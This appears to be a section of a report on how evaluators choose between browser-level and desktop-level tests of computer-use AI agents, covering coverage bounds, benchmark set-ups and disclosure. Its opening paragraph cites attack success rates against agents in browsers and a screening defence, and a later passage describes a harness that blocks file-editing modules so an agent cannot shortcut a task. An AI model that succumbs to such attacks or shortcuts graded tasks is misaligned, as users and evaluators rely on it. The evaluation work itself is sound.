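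Earlier results show that a low attack success rate in computer use doesn't guarantee safety in a browser either. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.82% of computer-use attempts and 29.7% of browser attempts. Anthropic's "auto mode", which screens incoming content for attacks and blocks dangerous actions, reduced the browser rate to zero. The 29.7% rate is for the model without these defences. Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, a product it doesn't offer in that configuration.

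## How evaluators choose a level

The right level of control depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. "This agent can order groceries online" and "this agent can do an office administrator's work" need different evidence, even if both claims are about the same model.

### From the claim to a list of tasks

The evaluator first lists tasks from the intended use and the programs and native interface elements each one involves. Records of real work are a better source than memory, because people forget steps they do without thinking, such as choosing a folder. The evaluator then marks which tasks an agent could finish at each level of control.

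A test covers a task only if the agent can carry out every necessary step. A browser-level test doesn't cover the invoice task, because the agent can't correct the spreadsheet. If the harness replaces a step with a command, the test covers the task only if the finished product will have that command.

Evaluators then decide whether the uncovered tasks are worth the cost of including them. Running a desktop machine adds little to what they pay for the model, so the main extra cost is often people's time. Shen and colleagues needed about 2,400 hours to write the 300 tasks in OS-Omni and another 400 to double-check them, or more than nine hours per task. That average includes web and phone tasks, so it doesn't show how much longer a desktop task takes to write than a browser task.

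Repeatability matters too, but it depends more on whether the websites are live or self-hosted than on the level of control.

### A bound on overall success

A simple calculation shows how much the uncovered tasks could matter. Suppose a test covers a share C of the intended tasks, and the agent succeeds on a share s of those. Let u be its unknown success rate on the rest. Then:

overall success = Cs + (1 − C)u

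Since u is between 0 and 1, overall success is between Cs and Cs + (1 − C). If C = 0.7 and s = 0.8, the range is 56% to 86%.

The range is 30 percentage points wide because the test leaves out 30% of the tasks, so running more browser tasks can't narrow it. Whether it is too wide depends on the completion rate a company needs. A company can accept the agent if it needs at least half its tasks completed, and reject it if it needs 90%. If it needs 75%, it has to test some of the tasks the test left out.

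The bound is stricter when an evaluator compares two agents. The agent that did better in the browser is certain to be better overall only if its lead is greater than (1 − C)/C, which is about 43 percentage points when C = 0.7 and about five when C = 0.95.

These calculations rest on several assumptions:

- The tested tasks represent the covered part of the intended work, and C reflects how often each task occurs.
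- The agent will have the same tools, instructions and permissions at work as in the test.
- The grading is correct.
- The evaluator knows s exactly.

The last assumption is never quite true. If s = 0.8 comes from 100 independent tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 72% and 88%, which widens the overall range to about 50% to 92%.

A small desktop test can narrow this range. Suppose the evaluator also gives the agent 20 of the uncovered tasks and it completes ten. The estimate of overall success becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%, with a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the range shrinks from 42 points to about 17. Writing and checking the 20 tasks would take about 190 hours at OS-Omni's rate.

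The bound also weights every failure equally. If one of the uncovered tasks is the monthly payroll, the evaluator should test it separately, even if it is a small share of the work.

### Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use

When Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025, it presented the model as mainly for web browsers, with some promise on phones, and chose its tests to match. The *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) gives the model's scores on two web benchmarks, Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager, and on AndroidWorld, which tests agents on Android phones. The card also has a row for OSWorld, which tests desktop control. Three rival models have scores there between 38.1% and 61.4%, while the entry for Google's model reads "OS control not yet supported".

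The model card is less clear about intended use. It lists "organizing files" as a suitable task. A browser test could support that claim for files in online storage, but not for files on the user's computer.

Google DeepMind published its test conditions separately, in *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025). For the web benchmarks, the service Anchor supplied the browser and carried out the model's actions. The company removed the "search" and "navigate" commands for Online-Mind2Web because the benchmark requires agents to start on a given website and forbids them to jump to another. This rule is easy to enforce in a browser harness, but on a desktop the agent could click the address bar and type, so the evaluator would have to check for violations afterwards.

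Some of WebVoyager's 643 tasks involved flights on dates that had passed or products that shops no longer listed. Google DeepMind moved the dates into the future and deleted the tasks that were still impossible, which left 559.

For AndroidWorld, Google withheld eight of Gemini's commands, including "navigate" and "drag and drop", and added three for opening an app, pressing and holding, and returning to the home screen. It tested Anthropic's models with Anthropic's own computer-use tool, leaving the unsuitable commands in place but telling the models not to use them. Gemini's 69.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 56.0% therefore come from set-ups that were not identical.

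Google DeepMind's safety testing relied partly on earlier evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which the new model is built. The company did not assess the new model under its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks from advanced AI, because the model could control only browsers and phones. This reasoning is open to question, since an agent confined to a browser can still send email, move money and use websites that run code. Even if it is sound, it would not apply to a model with desktop control.

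Google now supports control of desktops as well as browsers and phones. A developer who chooses the desktop setting for a Gemini 4 model needs desktop results for that model, because the 2025 scores come from an older model tested on websites and phones.

### Web tasks on a desktop

After collecting training data for ScaleCUA, Liu and colleagues "strongly recommend" that researchers run web tasks in native desktop environments. One reason is that an agent that sees only the page is missing menus and dialogs. Such an agent also finds it harder to explore. Without a back arrow, an agent that opens the wrong page may have to find a long way round through the site's links, or may have no way back. The researchers accept that their advice may require new benchmarks and the conversion of old ones.

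A developer can solve the back-arrow problem with less work by adding a command, as Google does. But that command would not help with a file or print window, so the recommendation is most convincing for agents that will work in people's own browsers.

Converting an old benchmark also makes its scores harder to compare. The browser's toolbar takes up part of the screen and the agent gains a right-click menu, so some tasks become easier or harder. An evaluator who converts a benchmark should run at least one familiar agent on both versions.

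OS-Omni follows the recommendation. Its web tasks run in a browser on an Ubuntu desktop, and the agent receives a full-screen screenshot. Shen and colleagues chose this format partly because every platform can supply it.

The main desktop set-up also limits the code an agent can send. The agent's short Python programs can move the mouse, type and wait, but the harness blocks the modules for handling files or running commands, so the agent can't finish a spreadsheet task by editing the file from its action code.

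The websites that Shen and colleagues wrote also keep the web tasks repeatable. In their simulated bank, for example, the date is always 1 June 2026, so a task that mentions "next Friday" has the same correct answer in every run.

### A structured browser harness by choice

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when information changes during a task, and a desktop would have been a poor choice for this. In one experiment, the agent looked up where a clinic session would take place and started to book it. The location on the clinic's website then changed without notice.

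Claude Opus 5 attempted each of 16 such bookings under three conditions. It completed none when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, two when the page included a reminder and a link to the original record, and 15 when the page also showed the new location. In 13 cases it succeeded with the location but failed without it, and the reverse never happened. If showing the location made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 4,000 experiments (2 × 0.5¹³).

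The agent used a browser harness that supplied a screenshot, the visible text and a numbered list of elements. The agent had a fixed set of browser actions, no command line and a limit of 48 actions. Kadu and colleagues chose this setup to reduce errors in reading the screen and controlling the pointer. With only 16 bookings, a few missed clicks in one condition could have hidden the effect or created a false one.

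All three conditions used the same harness, so its general advantages and disadvantages largely cancel out in comparisons between them, but not in comparisons with other benchmarks. The researchers note that the text list may raise scores and the agent's short memory may lower them, and they warn against reading the results as leaderboard scores.

The size of the effect could also change on a desktop. An agent that has to read the new location from a crowded screenshot might miss it, and showing the location would then help less. Kadu and colleagues planned a screenshot-only version of their insurance experiment, a companion to the clinic one. They stopped before running any model because the pages failed their checks: 18 of 144 pages didn't fit on the screen, and four of 404 values were unreadable. So they don't know whether their findings hold for other interfaces.

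*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a benchmark with two browser harnesses, one that uses text and one that uses the graphical interface. Both have the same websites, tasks and grading program, so an evaluator can check, without moving to a desktop, whether a result depends on the observation format.

### Does a browser-only product need only a browser-level test?

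A browser harness is suitable for testing a product that works only on websites if the product runs in the same harness. It may be unsuitable if "browser-only" just means that the user's work takes place on websites, because those websites can still open windows outside the page.

*HATS* (2026), a paper on generating training data for agents, lists 12 actions for a browser harness, including `upload_file` and `select_option`. A test with this list covers a product's uploads only if the product has the same upload command and doesn't have to find the file in a file picker.

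Someone who asks an assistant to download a bank statement expects to find it on their own computer. If the assistant's browser runs in the cloud, the file is saved there, and the product has to send it to the user. Neither an ordinary browser test nor a desktop test would check this step, so the evaluator would have to test the complete product.

Sign-in windows are harder for a browser-level agent to handle. Some sites open a second browser window for logging in through another company's account, and the agent won't see it if the harness follows only the first page. Other sites accept a passkey, a login credential that the user unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. The operating system may draw the passkey prompt itself, in which case a browser-level agent can't see it.

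A desktop agent might see the passkey prompt, but it can't supply a fingerprint, and most users shouldn't give it their PIN. The better test is whether the agent stops and asks for help. Google shows how to add a command for this, called `yield_to_user`, and its sample safety instructions require an agent to get the user's permission before logging in to an account or downloading a file. To test an agent that asks for permission, evaluators need a simulated user who sometimes agrees and sometimes refuses. They can then check whether the agent asked at the right moment, respected the answer and resumed the task correctly.

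A company can rely on a browser-level test if its product has the same commands as the test harness and leaves any other steps to the user. Otherwise, it should add a short desktop test of the file and sign-in windows that its users encounter.

### A shopping assistant

Suppose a company offers an assistant that finds products, compares prices and fills a basket in a cloud browser that the company controls through Playwright. The evaluator reviews 200 past requests. In 190 of them, the assistant needed only web pages and commands the product already has. The other ten involved files on the customer's computer, such as a photo of a lamp to match.

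Here C is 0.95. If the agent completes 85% of the covered tasks, its overall success rate is between about 81% and 86%. With 100 test tasks, the margin of error on the 85% is about seven points either way, so chance adds more uncertainty than the missing desktop tasks do. The company would learn more from additional shopping tasks than from a desktop test.

The company could test checkout in a simulated shop whenever it changes the agent, and run a smaller set of dated tasks on live shops before each release. If the agent must ask before buying, the final-state check should also confirm that it placed no order before the customer approved it.

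A consumer organisation that wants to compare finished products can test them through their own interfaces. *CAP* (2026) presents a benchmark of tasks that span several websites. Its developers tested five commercial browser agents this way, including Manus and Comet, with default settings. The results show what a customer would have received in late 2025, but not whether a good result came from the model, the commands or the product's design. The developers also ran three models in the open-source program browser-use, where differences between the scores are easier to attribute to the models.

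If the shopping assistant works in the customer's own browser, the company should run some tasks on a desktop, because the assistant can encounter saved-password windows, extensions and native drop-downs.

### An office assistant

An office assistant usually needs a desktop test. Suppose an evaluator samples 100 tasks from an accounts department. Staff did 55 of them entirely in web applications, and the other 45 involved an installed spreadsheet program, a shared folder or a printer. If the agent completes 90% of the web tasks, its success rate on all 100 could still be anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

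That range is too wide to plan staffing around. The company should test the assistant on the operating system its staff use, with the same programs, permissions and command-line access the assistant will have at work. Browser tests are still useful for the 55 web tasks, especially if developers want a quick check after each change.

Some products switch between browser-level and operating-system-level control. *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a desktop agent and a web agent that use the same model. The desktop agent works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, while the web agent also receives the DOM and has commands for tabs and navigation. An office product built this way needs tests of each agent with its own tools and of tasks that pass from one to the other, because the web agent might download a price list correctly and the desktop agent might then open last month's copy.

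If the department later moves its spreadsheets and files online, the evaluator should count again, because a rise in C from 0.55 to 0.95 could make the browser test sufficient for most decisions.

### A claim about general computer use

An evaluator can't calculate C for "using a computer", because nobody has a complete list of what people do with computers or how often they do it. A browser test leaves out too much, but a test on one desktop system can also mislead. Shen and colleagues argue that a strong score in one family of environments may reflect adaptation to that platform.

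An agent's average score also depends on how much weight each operating system gets. Shen and colleagues cite StatCounter figures for March 2026 that put Windows at 60.8% of the world's desktop web traffic, macOS at 14.8% and Linux at 3.2%. Gemini 4 Argon averages 64.6% if OS-Omni's three desktop scores count equally, but 56.3% if they are weighted by this traffic, because it did best on Ubuntu, which then gets the least weight. Web traffic is only a rough measure of how much work people do on each system, but equal weights are not much more realistic.

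A developer who wants to claim that an agent "can use a computer" should test it on several operating systems, installed programs and a wide range of websites, and publish each result separately. A narrower claim, such as "completes 67% of OS-Omni's Windows tasks from screenshots", is also reasonable. It is less impressive, but a buyer can check it and compare it with another agent's result.

### What to disclose

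Two scores on the same benchmark can come from quite different tests. On WebVoyager, Google DeepMind lists published scores of 88.9% for its own model and 87.0% for OpenAI's, a lead of about two points. When Browserbase ran both companies' models on the same tasks, on the same day, with the same harness, they scored 79.9% and 61.0%, a lead of 19 points. Part of the change may come from differences between OpenAI's product and the model it offered to developers. Readers can't explain such a change unless evaluators publish their test conditions.

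An evaluator should disclose at least the following:

- **The level of control.** The report should name the browser or operating system and the tool that carries out the actions. If an agent can use both a browser interface and the desktop, the report should describe both. It should also identify simulated websites, as Zhou and colleagues do for the WebVoyager copies in CUA-Lite.
- **The observation format.** *Qwen-CUA* is clear on this point: by default, the agent receives only screenshots, without the DOM or an accessibility tree. Limits on text matter too. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, the text-based agent has a limit of 26,000 tokens, after which the harness replaces its oldest steps with a short summary.
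- **The allowed actions.** Zhou and colleagues publish a table of every mouse and keyboard action and another of the extra tools in each environment. The report should also give the step limit, say whether the agent had a command line, and explain whether the harness blocked forbidden actions or the instructions merely discouraged them.
- **The substitute commands.** These include commands for attaching files, choosing from drop-downs, answering dialogs and going back. The evaluator should report how often the agent used each one and whether the finished product will have it.
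- **The excluded tasks.** The report should give the original number of tasks, the number removed and the reasons. Impossible tasks, such as booking a flight for a date that has passed, belong in a separate count from tasks that the harness couldn't reach. Runs that failed for technical reasons also need a count. *Qwen-CUA* reports complete records for 359 of 360 OSWorld tasks, so the missing one could change the score by less than 0.3 points. If an evaluator removes 30% of the intended tasks because they need a desktop, the effect could be a hundred times larger.
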